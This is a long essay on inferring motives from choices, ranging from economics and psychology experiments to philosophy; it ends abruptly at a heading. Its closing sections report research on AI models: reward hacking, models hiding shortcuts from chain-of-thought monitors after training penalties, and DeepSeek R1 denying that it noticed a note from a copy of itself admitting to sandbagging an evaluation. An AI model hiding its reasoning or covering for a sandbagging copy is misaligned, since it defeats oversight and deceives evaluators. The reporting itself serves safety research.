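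Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment is close, but not identical, to the one between inclination and principle. Commitment includes loyalty to a group, which can be a principle without being a moral one. It can also be self-directed, as in Sen's example, mentioned by Pauer-Studer, of women who accept a marginal position in society and for whom focusing on their own goals would be important. Sen also regarded acts of sympathy as egoistic in an important sense, because the helper's own welfare rises with the other person's. That seems too strong, because the good feeling need not have been the helper's aim.

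A revealed-preference theorist can reply that utility is not meant to measure welfare. On Gul and Pesendorfer's view, a student who gives from duty, even though it leaves her worse off, still has a higher utility for giving than for not giving, because she chose it. Isaac defends a version of this reply in which economists include moral motives in the utility function. They would have good reason to, since news about labour practices has led Americans to boycott certain beers, fruit and newspapers, and a function containing only goods and prices would not explain why.

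The reply defends the theory of choice against Sen's objection, but economists who accept it can no longer infer from a choice that the chooser is better off. They would have to establish separately which gifts came from commitment.

### What the chooser believes

Daniel Hausman objects that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), he calls the notion of revealed preference unclear and says economists should abandon it. Beck illustrates the problem with Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would probably mispredict what Sam chooses at the next meal.

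The fair sale to a lone customer has the same weakness, because a merchant who only wants money would also charge fairly if he thought the customer was an inspector in disguise.

Hausman thinks game theory shows the problem especially clearly. A merchant deciding whether to cheat has to consider how bad it would be if the customer complained and how good it would be if the customer kept quiet. Only the customer chooses between those outcomes, so the merchant's choices may never reveal how he ranks them. A defender of the revealed-preference view can define the merchant's preference as what he would choose if he had the option. That definition is reasonable, but it means we infer the preference rather than observe it.

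Economists have better replies about belief. An experimenter can control much of what people believe, as Andreoni and Miller did when they explained the payoffs and had a randomly selected student check that the payments followed the rules. Economists can also infer beliefs from other choices, especially bets. Suppose the merchant can choose between a prize of £100 if the customer is an inspector and the same prize if a fair coin lands heads. If he prefers the first, he presumably thinks the customer is more likely than not to be an inspector. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that sufficiently consistent choices between bets determine both a person's probabilities and their utilities. But this assumes that a prize is worth the same to the person whatever turns out to be true. If the merchant expects a large fine if the customer is an inspector, he may value the £100 more in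 that case, and an economist who relied on his bets would then overestimate how likely he thinks it is.

Answering both Sen and Hausman leaves revealed-preference theory more modest than its name suggests. Utility need not measure welfare, and choices reveal utility only with the help of assumptions about belief. Beck adds that if a preference is only a pattern of choices, it cannot explain any of them. Saying that the merchant charged a fair price because he prefers to would mean only that he is someone who charges fair prices. Economists who only want to predict prices can accept that. Kant would have agreed with them that the merchant's sales show little, but he was asking about the merchant's maxim, which they leave out.

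### Can anyone measure an agent's goals?

In a paper on artificial intelligence, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further and deny that anyone can objectively measure whether a system is pursuing a goal. They mainly criticise a behavioural measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, which rates a system as directed towards a goal to the extent that assuming it is pursuing that goal predicts what it does. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze scores highly for wanting cheese, and one that moves at random scores low. Developers would like to know similar things about language models, for instance whether a model is trying to stop people from getting administrator access to its weights.

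Some of the difficulties are technical. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering does as well as the best strategy. The measure therefore gives a score of zero whether or not the mouse is looking for cheese. With two mice, one may move away from the cheese as a bluff or because it has a poor sense of smell. To interpret the move, an observer has to model what each mouse thinks the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

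The more basic difficulty is saying what the goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a goal can always be described in more or less detail, and that there is no general way to tell which description is right. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a model fits a system, rather than detecting a property of the system itself.

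They do not think looking inside the system solves this. In one test, they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a second program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence that goals leave no trace inside a system, because very different weights can do the same job and raw weights are particularly hard to interpret. The tasks used different data, so giving the networks new examples to classify would probably have made them easy to tell apart.

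Gul and Pesendorfer would keep the utility function and drop any claim about the mind. Rajcic and Søgaard would also keep measures of goals as useful tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions, but they would rather put AI agents in realistic simulations and watch what the agents do. Their examples show that one set of observations can fit many goals, but the next set may fit some of those goals better than others. If the mouse ignores a bowl of grain and runs to a new piece of cheese, it was probably not just looking for something to eat.

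## The experimental view: situations can be arranged so that motives part

The mouse's choice of cheese over grain is informative only because somebody put the grain there. Experimenters study moral motives the same way. They list the motives that could explain a good deed, look for a situation where those motives would lead to different choices, and keep everything else the same. Changing one feature to see whether the choice changes with it is a *counterfactual test*. The sale to a lone customer was such a test, but its probabilities were made up. Experiments replace some of those guesses with counts of what people did.

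People remember their earlier choices, so experimenters often randomly assign them to different versions of a situation and compare the groups. Suppose 70% of people help in one version and 40% in the other. Sampling error aside, the feature that differs must matter to at least 30% of people, but we can't tell which of the helpers they are. A test can therefore show that a motive is common without showing that any particular person has it.

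### Adding a slice of cake

Sen's polite guest, who switches from the small piece of cake to the medium one when the host adds a large one, is a problem for the revealed-preference view, but his choices are also evidence about his motives. Someone with a small appetite would take the small piece both times, so the switch suggests that Sen's guest is instead following a rule against taking the largest. It doesn't show whether he follows the rule out of respect for the other guests or to look well-mannered. The host could test this by leaving him alone with the plate, although even then he might avoid the largest piece so that he can think of himself as polite.

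Changing the menu can also expose people who are looking for an excuse. Ridout (2020), in *A Model of Justification*, discusses an experiment from 1979 in which people chose between two rooms, each showing a film. One room was empty and the other had a person in a wheelchair in it. When both rooms showed the same film, people did not typically choose the empty room, but when the films were different, they did. Ridout imagines one person who makes these three choices:

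- film 1 alone, rather than film 2 alone
- film 1 with the stranger, rather than film 1 alone
- film 2 alone, rather than film 1 with the stranger

These choices form a cycle, so a fixed ranking alone can't explain them. In Ridout's model, the person has a fixed ranking, with film 1 alone at the top and film 1 with the stranger at the bottom, but only picks options that a good and reasonable person might pick. There is no decent reason to avoid the stranger if the films are the same, but a decent person might simply prefer film 2 if they differ.

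The circle is evidence against a steady wish for the stranger's company and against simple indifference to how the choice looks. A wish to seem decent fits it well, but the model doesn't distinguish between seeming decent to others and to oneself. Ridout applies the same idea to Christine Exley's 2016 experiment, in which people chose between money for themselves and money for a charity. They valued the donation less when it was risky and their own payment was certain, but they were happy to take the risk when their own payment was the risky one. A reluctance to give explains both responses, which no single attitude to risk can do.

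Three options are enough to refute the model. Sen's guest would refute it if he wants as much cake as possible. When he takes the small piece over the medium one, the model implies that every ranking he could defend puts small above medium. Adding a large piece doesn't change those rankings, so he still couldn't defend taking the medium piece, yet he takes it. So someone who follows a rule about manners can behave differently from someone who just needs an excuse, even if both describe their manners in the same words.

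### Letting people leave

The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades testing whether people ever help others for the others' sake. In *Why Act for the Public Good?* (1994), he listed four motives: *egoism* aims at one's own welfare, *altruism* at another person's, *collectivism* at a group's, and *principlism* (acting on principle) at upholding a moral principle such as justice. Altruism in Batson's sense is an inclination, because he thought it came from feeling for the other person.

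His best-known experiment, which he and his colleagues published in 1981, tested altruism against one kind of egoism. Watching someone suffer is unpleasant, and people may help just to make the unpleasantness stop. If so, they should be less willing to help when they can simply leave.

In the experiment, 44 students watched what they thought was live video of a woman called Elaine receiving electric shocks. She was an actor on videotape. She appeared clearly upset by the shocks, and the experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Some students could leave after the second of ten rounds, while others would have to watch all ten. Some had also read that Elaine shared their values and interests, which Batson expected to make them feel for her, and others had read that she didn't.

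| Students who agreed to take Elaine's place | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed unlike them | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed like them | 91% | 82% |

The students who thought Elaine was unlike them behaved much as the egoistic explanation predicts. Those who thought she was like them helped whether or not they could leave, so a wish to stop watching can't have been the main reason for most of them. There were only eleven students in each group, but the difference between 18% and 91% is too large for chance to explain.

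Principle also explains that difference poorly, because a duty to spare someone pain should not depend on shared interests. Guilt and pride are harder to rule out, because a student who leaves still has a conscience and might expect to feel worse about abandoning someone like herself.

In 1988, Batson and his colleagues tested whether people help in order to feel proud of helping. Participants expected to have a chance to save someone from shocks, and some then learned that the person would not get the shocks after all. If pride were the motive, this news should have disappointed them. Those who felt the most empathy were as pleased as if they had prevented the shocks themselves. This is good evidence against pride as the motive, but it comes from what participants said about their mood rather than from their choices.

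In 1997 Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed another rival explanation. They argued that people who feel for someone also feel at one with them, so helping that person is partly helping themselves. In their studies, empathy no longer predicted helping once they controlled for this feeling of oneness. Batson's group replied with experiments that found no such effect. If Cialdini is right, the distinction between self-directed and other-directed motives is unclear in the cases where people seem least selfish.

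Another of Batson's experiments set sympathy against fairness. In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), participants heard an interview with Sheri, a seriously ill child on a waiting list for treatment, and could move her ahead of other children who needed it more or had waited longer. Of the participants asked to imagine how Sheri felt, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of those asked to stay objective. Someone guided only by fairness would have left her where she was. Most situations don't separate the two motives this clearly, because sympathy and fairness usually lead to the same act.

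### Wanting to look fair

In 1997 Batson and colleagues published a test of people who say they care about fairness. Each participant had to assign one task to themselves and another to a second participant, who didn't exist. One task could earn tickets for a prize draw, and the other was dull and earned nothing. The instructions mentioned that most people thought flipping a coin was the fairest way to decide, and there was a coin within reach.

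Ten of the 20 participants flipped the coin. Nine of them gave themselves the better task, as did nine of the ten who didn't flip it. If everyone who flipped the coin had obeyed it, the chance of nine or more getting the better task would have been about 1%. Around five should have won it honestly, so about four probably ignored the result or found a reason to flip again, though we can't tell which four.

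These four can't have cared mainly about being fair. But if they had cared only about the prize, they wouldn't have needed to flip the coin. The remaining explanation is that they wanted to look fair, perhaps to themselves, and still get the prize. In a later study the experimenters labelled the sides of the coin, and most of those who flipped still got the prize, so it seems unlikely that the four had just lost track of which side meant what.

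The results changed when participants sat in front of a mirror, which psychologists use to make people more aware of themselves. Those who flipped the coin then gave the better task to the other person half the time, as expected from a fair coin. The mirror may have reminded them of a principle they already held. It may also have made it harder to cheat and still feel honest, in which case they acted fairly to protect their self-image. The experiment separates people who acted fairly from people who flipped the coin and ignored the result, but it doesn't show why the first group acted fairly.

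### Not knowing and not being seen

Economists study generosity with the *dictator game*, in which one person decides how to divide money with another who has no say. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes a version in which the dictator can take $6 and leave the other person $1, or take $5 and leave $5. Most people choose the equal split, which seems to show that they want a fair result.

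Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), tested this conclusion by hiding what each option would pay the other person. Dictators still saw that one option paid them $6 and the other $5. Half the time the payoffs were the same as before, and half the time the $6 option was also better for the other person. Dictators could find out which case applied by clicking a button, which was free.

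A dictator who wanted a fair result would click to reveal the payoffs, but 44% didn't. When the hidden payoffs were the same as in the original game, 63% took the $6, compared with 26% of those who had seen the payoffs from the start. So concern for the other person's payoff can't explain all the generosity in the original game. Many people seem to have been generous because they couldn't avoid knowing what the selfish choice would do to the other person.

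The experimenters also tried a version with two dictators, where the unequal result came about only if both chose it. Everyone knew the payoffs, and either dictator could prevent that result by giving up a dollar, but neither could be sure of having caused it, so the blame was uncertain. About 65% chose selfishly.

The finding about ignorance has held up well. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replicated it with a double-blind procedure, in which even the experimenters could not match people to their choices. This makes it less likely that the dictators were just worried about what the experimenter would think. In 2023 Linh Vu and colleagues combined the results of 56 tests of the finding, with 6,531 participants. When people could choose whether to see the information, about 40% avoided it, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when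 people had it from the start.

The reason people avoid the information is less certain. Some may not click because they are in a hurry or haven't understood what the button does. Exley and Judd Kessler tested this in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (2021), using control versions in which ignorance couldn't protect anyone's image. Many people still avoided the information in these versions. Image did play a part, but a much smaller one than earlier work had suggested. Some dictators may also have been following a rule against *knowingly* leaving someone with a dollar, which they could obey by staying ignorant.

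In *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me* (2006), Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes tested generosity by asking people to divide $10 with a stranger, then offering them the option to leave with $9 instead. If they left, the stranger would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game.

Someone who only wants money has no reason to leave, because keeping the whole $10 pays more. Neither does someone who cares how much the stranger gets, because they could keep $9 and give the stranger $1. Yet 11 of 40 people left. In a second study, 9 of 21 left under the same conditions, but only 1 of 24 left when the stranger would never find out where any money had come from. So people were paying to avoid the stranger's disappointment or bad opinion. The experiment doesn't separate these two motives, which can differ because I might dislike letting you down even if you would never blame me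 for it.

Tomas Broberg and colleagues repeated the test in 2007 but asked people the lowest price they would accept to leave the game. The average was 82% of the money in the game. In 2012 Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier tested the idea with door-to-door fundraising. Some households got a flyer announcing when a fundraiser would visit, and 9% to 25% fewer of them opened the door. When the flyer included a "do not disturb" box to tick, donations fell by 28% to 42%, mostly because of fewer small gifts. The people who still opened the door and gave had passed up an easy way to avoid the request, much like the students who stayed to help Elaine.

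### Changing what others give

A donor who doesn't mind being seen and could easily have stayed away might still be giving for the warm glow. Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman tried to isolate this motive in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving* (2008). They gave each participant $10 and allotted another $10 to a charity the participant chose. For each dollar the participant gave, they cut their own contribution by a dollar, so the charity got $10 regardless of what the participant did.

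About 57% of the participants gave something, and the average gift was 20% of their money. Nobody who understood the rules could have been trying to help the charity. Warm glow is one explanation. But each dollar given also saved the experimenters a dollar, so some participants may have wanted to help them. Others may have given because they thought they were expected to in an experiment about giving. A person who thinks everyone should give a tenth of what they receive would also have given, whether or not it felt good.

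The design also can't show how much warm glow matters when a gift does some good, because it removes any effect on the charity. To measure that, economists usually look at *crowding out*. Suppose the government taxes a donor $1 and gives it to her favourite charity. If she cares only about what the charity can do, she will give exactly $1 less, because the charity already has that dollar from her tax. If she enjoys giving, she will cut her gift by less.

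Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, show that measuring this once is not enough. They describe a donor's motives with the function

U = (1 − α − β) × ln x + α × ln G + β × ln g

where x is the money the donor keeps, G is the total that the charity gets and g is the donor's own gift. The weight α stands for altruism and β for warm glow. Suppose a donor has $46 and a foundation is giving $4. We then move $6 from the donor to the foundation's gift.

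| | Gift when the donor has $46 and the foundation gives $4 | Gift when the donor has $40 and the foundation gives $10 | Fall in the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism only (α = 0.6, β = 0) | $26 | $20 | $6 |
| Warm glow only (α = 0, β = 0.5) | $23 | $20 | $3 |

The altruist wants the charity to have $30 and makes up the difference, while the other donor gives half of whatever she has. But infinitely many mixtures of the two motives can produce the same fall in giving. If a gift drops by 80 cents for each dollar moved, the donor might have an α of 0.40 and a β of 0.10, or an α and a β of 0.35 each, or might feel only warm glow, with a β of 0.80.

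Measuring again when the foundation is giving much more can narrow this down. An extra book matters less to a child who already has many, but the glow from giving one needn't fade. So if donors have both motives, crowding out should shrink as others give more.

To test this, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues worked with the American Red Cross. They paired each of 85 students with a different child whose home had been badly damaged in a fire. The students could give part of $40 or $46 towards books for the child, on top of a fixed gift from a foundation. They knew nobody else would buy the child books. Each student made six decisions, with the foundation giving between $4 and $34, and the experimenters carried out one of the six. The procedure was double-blind.

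When the foundation gave little, students cut their gifts by about 97 cents for each dollar moved, which is almost what pure altruism predicts. When it gave a lot, they cut them by about 82 cents. The evidence for this difference is moderate (p = 0.07), but the evidence is stronger in decisions where the foundation gave more and the student's own money stayed the same (p = 0.013). An experimenter who took only the first measurement would have concluded that the students were pure altruists.

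Fitting the function to all the choices gave an α of 0.594 and a β of 0.021, so warm glow made up only about 3% of the students' generosity. Of the 78 students whose motives could be estimated separately, 37 seemed to be moved by altruism alone, 33 by both motives and 8 by warm glow alone. These results are compatible with Crumpler and Grossman's, whose participants gave a fifth of their money when giving made no difference. The students gave about half of theirs, but their gifts did make a difference. The charitable causes also differed, and as Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues point out, people might give to their old university for different reasons than to a child after a fire.

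A student with a high α cares how many books the child gets. She may feel sorry for the child, or she may think that a child who has lost everything ought to have some books. A high β is just as ambiguous. One of the paper's examples of a warm-glow giver is someone who feels guilty unless they donate a certain percentage of their income, but someone who believes they have a duty to donate that percentage would give the same amount. The experiment separates people who aim at a result from people who aim at giving, but people in either group could be acting from feeling or on principle.

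### Choosing as if others chose likewise

Some economists have tried to measure principle directly. They take from Kant the idea of asking what would happen if everyone acted as you do, and turn it into a number. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, use a function that, in its basic form, amounts to

U = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other person chose likewise − α × amount behind − β × amount ahead

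κ is the weight a person gives to the Kantian question. α and β now measure how much the person dislikes having less than the other person (α) or more (β).

Dictator games like Andreoni and Miller's can't reveal κ. Suppose that chance decides who will be the dictator, and that Clara plans to keep s and give o if it is her. If the other person chose likewise, Clara would get s in one role and o in the other. Her choice therefore depends on

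(1 − κ) × s + κ × (s + o) = s + κ × o

An altruist who gave the other person's payoff a weight of κ would choose in exactly the same way. Laslier (2021), in *Universalization and altruism*, proves more generally that in two-player games where chance assigns the roles, any pattern of play that is stable among people with a Kantian weight of κ is also stable among altruists with the same weight.

The reverse isn't always true. In Laslier's example, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 2.5. Altruists can sustain cooperation with a weight of one quarter, but Kantians need a third. Cooperation would therefore point to altruism at weights between one quarter and one third, but it wouldn't point to the Kantian motive alone at any weight.

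Van Leeuwen and Alger get around this by also asking people what they expect the other player to do. In one of their trust games, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or invest. If she invests, the second player can share, which gives both players R points, or keep 90 points and leave her with 10.

Suppose Clara is sure that the other player would keep the money. Investing would then get her 10 points instead of 30, whatever R is. If she cares only about what she and the other player will actually get, raising R from 50 to 70 should not change her first move.

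But suppose she has a κ of 0.25, doesn't mind being behind, and would share if she were the second player. Investing costs her 20 points in the real game, which count for 0.75 × 20 = 15. In the imagined game, where the other player does as she does, she gains R − 30 in both roles. With R at 50, this gain counts for 0.25 × 2 × 20 = 10, so she doesn't invest. With R at 70, it counts for 20, so she invests, even though she doesn't expect anyone to receive R.

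In the experiment, 136 participants at Tilburg University each made choices in 18 games and stated their beliefs about the others, and were paid for accuracy. The estimates for 24 of them were too extreme to believe. Treating the other 112 as a single average person gave a κ of 0.10, alongside a dislike of being behind (0.16) and of being ahead (0.24). When Van Leeuwen and Alger sorted people into two or three types, every type had a κ between 0.09 and 0.15, and including κ made the model fit clearly better. But the size of κ depends on other assumptions. Under the assumption that people value each extra point less the more they have, the average κ doubles to 0.20.

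Researchers disagree somewhat about what κ measures. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, note that the same choices could come from people who assume that others are like them, or who half-believe that their own choice will influence what others do. Van Leeuwen and Alger reply that such mistakes count as part of a person's beliefs, which their study measured. This is a good answer if people report their beliefs accurately.

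A bigger problem is that κ has little to do with honesty. When a merchant overcharges a customer by £5, the merchant gains what the customer loses. If he imagines being in either role with equal probability, the overcharge makes no difference to him on average, so he acts on self-interest and overcharges. The same thing happens in the *ultimatum game*, where one player proposes a split and the other can refuse it, leaving both with nothing. Van Leeuwen and Alger predict that someone with a κ of 0.2 and no other concern for others would propose the unequal split every time, which Kant's honest shopkeeper would not do.

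A newer experiment, reported in Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), *Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us?*, more closely resembles the shop example. Participants decided whether to make a gain that would cause someone else a loss. In half the decisions, the instructions described this as selling a defective item to a willing buyer. Roles were always assigned at random, but only some decisions came with a reminder that the participant could just as easily have been the other person.

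People chose selfishly less often when they had the reminder, and more often when the instructions used the language of buying and selling. According to the estimates, the market language made people less bothered by being ahead of the other person but left κ about the same. If this is right, a person's concern for others in a neutrally worded experiment may not reliably predict how they would treat a customer.

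This is also a dictator game, so separating κ from altruism requires assuming that the reminder brings out only the Kantian motive. The reminder could just as well make people feel sorrier for the buyer. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe discuss other explanations, including that people may behave better when they aren't sure their decision will count. Other economists have tested this explanation with sealed envelopes. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses the formula to estimate a κ for the language model GPT-4o.

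### Motives missing from the list

Researchers can attribute people's choices only to the motives their model includes. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe used the Tilburg data to study why people refuse low offers in the ultimatum game. In their model, people refuse only if they dislike being behind, which the paper calls spite, although a higher κ can make a mildly spiteful person refuse more offers. Two of the three types of people they found would refuse some offers. In a dictator game, one of these types would give nothing and the other would give a substantial share.

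The generous type and the stingy type probably refuse for different reasons. Someone might turn down £1 out of £10 because she thinks nobody should accept such treatment, even if she doesn't resent the other player's £9. The model has no term for this motive, so it would classify her refusals as spite.

Silva-Leander and Seth (2017), in *Revealed preferences with plural motives*, are unusually explicit about the assumptions behind such inferences. They imagine an observer who wants to know whether a choice came from self-interest or from moral reasons. The observer assumes that at least one of these was at work, and that one person's self-interest is independent of another's. If the probability that self-interest would explain one person's choice is one half, the probability that it would explain the same choice by all ten people in a group is less than one in a thousand. So the more people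 make the same choice, the less likely it is that self-interest would explain all their choices.

This reasoning is sensible when people's interests differ, but it fails for merchants in a busy market, who all profit from a reputation for honesty. A hundred of them charging fair prices is therefore hardly better evidence of principle than one. If some of them charge the usual price out of habit, an observer who ruled out habit at the start has no way to notice.

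Experimenters can test for a motive only after someone has thought of it. In 1981 Batson considered sympathy and the wish to stop watching. New experiments tested for pride in 1988 and for a sense of oneness with the person in need in 1997. The students who offered to take Elaine's place may have had any of these motives, or one that nobody has suggested yet.

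## The process view: reasons, reports and inner workings must be examined too

Each student who offered to take Elaine's place did so for some reason, whether or not a psychologist had thought of it. On the process view, that reason is a fact about how the choice came about. The student's thoughts at the time, any later report she gives of them and her brain activity are all evidence of that fact, and an investigator who looks only at her offer ignores this evidence.

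The process view is strongest where different motives lead to the same choice in every situation. Suppose two pupils always get full marks, one by working out the answers and the other by copying from someone who never makes a mistake. No further exam could show which of them was copying, but a teacher might find out by asking to see their working. Similarly, Kant's merchant might be honest only to spare himself the anxiety of lying. He could then charge the same prices all his life as a merchant who thought cheating was wrong, and the two would differ only in how they decided.

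### What choices are evidence of

Dietrich and List defend *mentalism* in economics, the view that the preferences and beliefs in economic theories are real mental states. Its rival, *behaviourism*, treats them as convenient ways of redescribing what people do. Dietrich and List think Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how ancient people lived. Similarly, an economist could study only choices and still have a theory about what people want.

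Dietrich and List also see no reason to restrict the evidence to choices. Physicists had a theory that required the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, long before they had an instrument that could detect it. Economists can likewise expand their evidence beyond what people buy to include what they say and what happens in their brains.

Their main argument is that our best theories of choice all contain something that functions as a preference or a belief. In other sciences, we provisionally accept that whatever our best theories require exists, unless we have other reasons to doubt those theories. If economics is like other sciences, we should do the same for preferences and beliefs. A behaviourist can reject this argument and use a theory to make predictions without believing that everything it mentions exists, as some philosophers do even with electrons.

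Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that people have preferences, not whether Anna's gifts come from pity or a sense of duty. But mentalism does give economists a reason to keep looking for the motive. The rival explanations of the polite guest's choices attribute different thoughts to him. Dietrich and List point out that these explanations therefore predict different answers if someone asks him why he made those choices and he replies truthfully.

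### Different reasons, same verdicts

As consequentialising showed, moral theories can agree about every act and still disagree about the reasons. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, describe a moral theory in terms of which properties of the options matter in each situation and how sets of those properties weigh against each other. The theory permits an act if the act's relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every alternative. What matters and how much it matters therefore determine which acts are permitted, but we can't always infer them from the permitted acts.

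Suppose a merchant trades in a town with fixed prices and in a bazaar. He thinks that all that matters in the town is whether he charges the listed price, and all that matters in the bazaar is whether both sides freely agree. His partner thinks that all that matters anywhere is following the local custom. If the custom in each place matches the merchant's rule for it, the partners will approve of exactly the same sales.

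Dietrich and List prove that this kind of rewriting is always possible. If a theory of the kind they study yields a given set of verdicts, then some theory of that kind yields the same verdicts with a set of relevant properties that does not vary between situations. However, some of these properties may have to refer to the situation, as "following the local custom" does.

But verdicts do rule out some reasons. A theory based only on each piece of cake's own properties, and not on how it compares with the others on the plate, cannot produce the polite guest's rule.

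### Helping without looking

Other people can sometimes see part of how a person decides. If I ask a friend for a lift to the airport and she says yes at once, I learn more about her than if she first asks what time the flight leaves, even if she would have taken me either way.

Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak explained why in *Cooperate Without Looking* (2015). In each round of their game, a helper holds an envelope that contains her temptation to let her partner down. The temptation is usually low but occasionally high, and she can look inside before deciding whether to cooperate. Her partner sees whether she looked and what she did, then stays or leaves.

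Let a be what the helper gains from each round of cooperation and w the chance of another round, so that cooperating for as long as the game lasts is worth a ÷ (1 − w) to her. Let p be the chance that the temptation is low, and let c_L and c_H be what she would gain by cheating when it is low and when it is high. A helper who looks will cooperate every time only if

a ÷ (1 − w) ≥ c_H

while a helper who never looks only has to resist the average temptation:

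a ÷ (1 − w) ≥ p × c_L + (1 − p) × c_H

Suppose a is 1 and w is 0.9, so that lasting cooperation is worth 10. The temptation is 2 in nine rounds out of ten and 30 in the other. A helper who looked would cheat as soon as she saw the 30. Without looking, she could expect to gain only 4.8 by cheating, so she would do better to cooperate.

Now suppose the helper's partner gains 1 when she cooperates and loses 20 when she cheats. If she cheats only when the temptation is high, the partner can expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 per round. So it makes sense for the partner to leave anyone who looks, even someone who has cooperated so far, which gives the helper a good reason not to look.

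Observers can thus tell reliable helpers from unreliable ones by whether they looked, before their conduct differs. This doesn't show that the reliable helpers are good, because in this model a completely selfish helper would also choose not to look. Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested the idea in 2016 and found that people were less likely to check what helping would cost when others could see whether they had checked. Those who helped without checking were more trustworthy in a later game, so not checking was an informative sign even though people did it partly for an audience.

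What a person avoids seeing also matters. The helper in this model avoids learning what she would lose by helping, whereas the dictators who left the payoffs hidden avoided learning what their choice would cost someone else.

### Asking people why

The easiest way to learn about someone's reasons is to ask. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often can't answer correctly, even when they have nothing to hide. In their best-known study, shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row. About 40% preferred the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

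People are less likely to help a stranger in trouble when others are present, but participants in Bibb Latané and John Darley's experiments insisted that the others had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson found that people who only read about an experiment tended to give the same explanations as those who had taken part. They concluded that participants were often relying on common beliefs about why people do things, rather than observing their own minds.

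Kant worried that people flatter themselves about their motives, but the position of a pair of stockings has no bearing on anyone's pride. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people would misjudge their motives even if they were perfectly honest with themselves.

Their critics think the evidence shows less than this. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that many of the studies asked participants about a difference between two groups, though each participant had seen only one version of the experiment. Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that the shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed at least as good as the previous one. Their choices would then have depended on how good the stockings seemed, and position would have mattered only because it determined which pair they examined last.

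How accurately people report their thinking also depends on how they are asked. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report fairly accurately what they are thinking while they do a task, but are less accurate when they explain it later. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces and then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Participants noticed only about a third of the swaps in the ordinary procedure, but 80% when an interviewer first helped them relive making the choice.

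People can also be tricked into defending moral opinions opposite to the ones they gave. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked people to rate moral statements on a form, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of them. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it. A merchant who sincerely says that he charges fair prices because cheating is wrong may therefore have thought of this reason only when someone asked. His stated reason is better evidence of his motive if he gave it while thinking aloud as he set the price.

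### Reasoning that a model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. Reading it can expose *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut its developers did not intend. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that a model caught far more reward hacking when it read another model's reasoning than when it saw only that model's actions and outputs.

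Models penalised for reasoning about shortcuts may just stop mentioning them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. The run was small and produced no model that Google released.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

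An investigator who counted hacking words would have thought the model was becoming more honest. Suppose half of its solutions used shortcuts and it never mentioned hacking in the other half. If its reasoning didn't mention hacking, the chance that it had taken a shortcut anyway would be about 10% at the start of training and 27% at the end. Its reasoning would still be useful evidence at the end of training, since it still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts, but not mentioning hacking would be much weaker evidence that it hadn't taken one.

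Reasoning can also be honest but have little to do with the act. One way to check is to change the reasoning and see whether the act changes. Aditya and Gerson did this with DeepSeek R1. While taking a maths test, R1 found a note, apparently written by an earlier copy of itself. The writer admitted making the questions too easy so that nobody could accurately assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 answered "no" 46.9% of the time.

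R1 often reasoned that it was the same model that wrote the note and should act consistently with it. Aditya and Gerson made R1 rewrite sentences about the earlier copy whenever they appeared, and the rate of deception fell to 33.0%. So these sentences influenced R1's behavior, although it still deceived in a third of cases without them. The test doesn't show which idea in the sentences mattered, and loyalty to a copy of oneself is not quite the same motive as a wish to be consistent.

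### Asking a model about its own conduct

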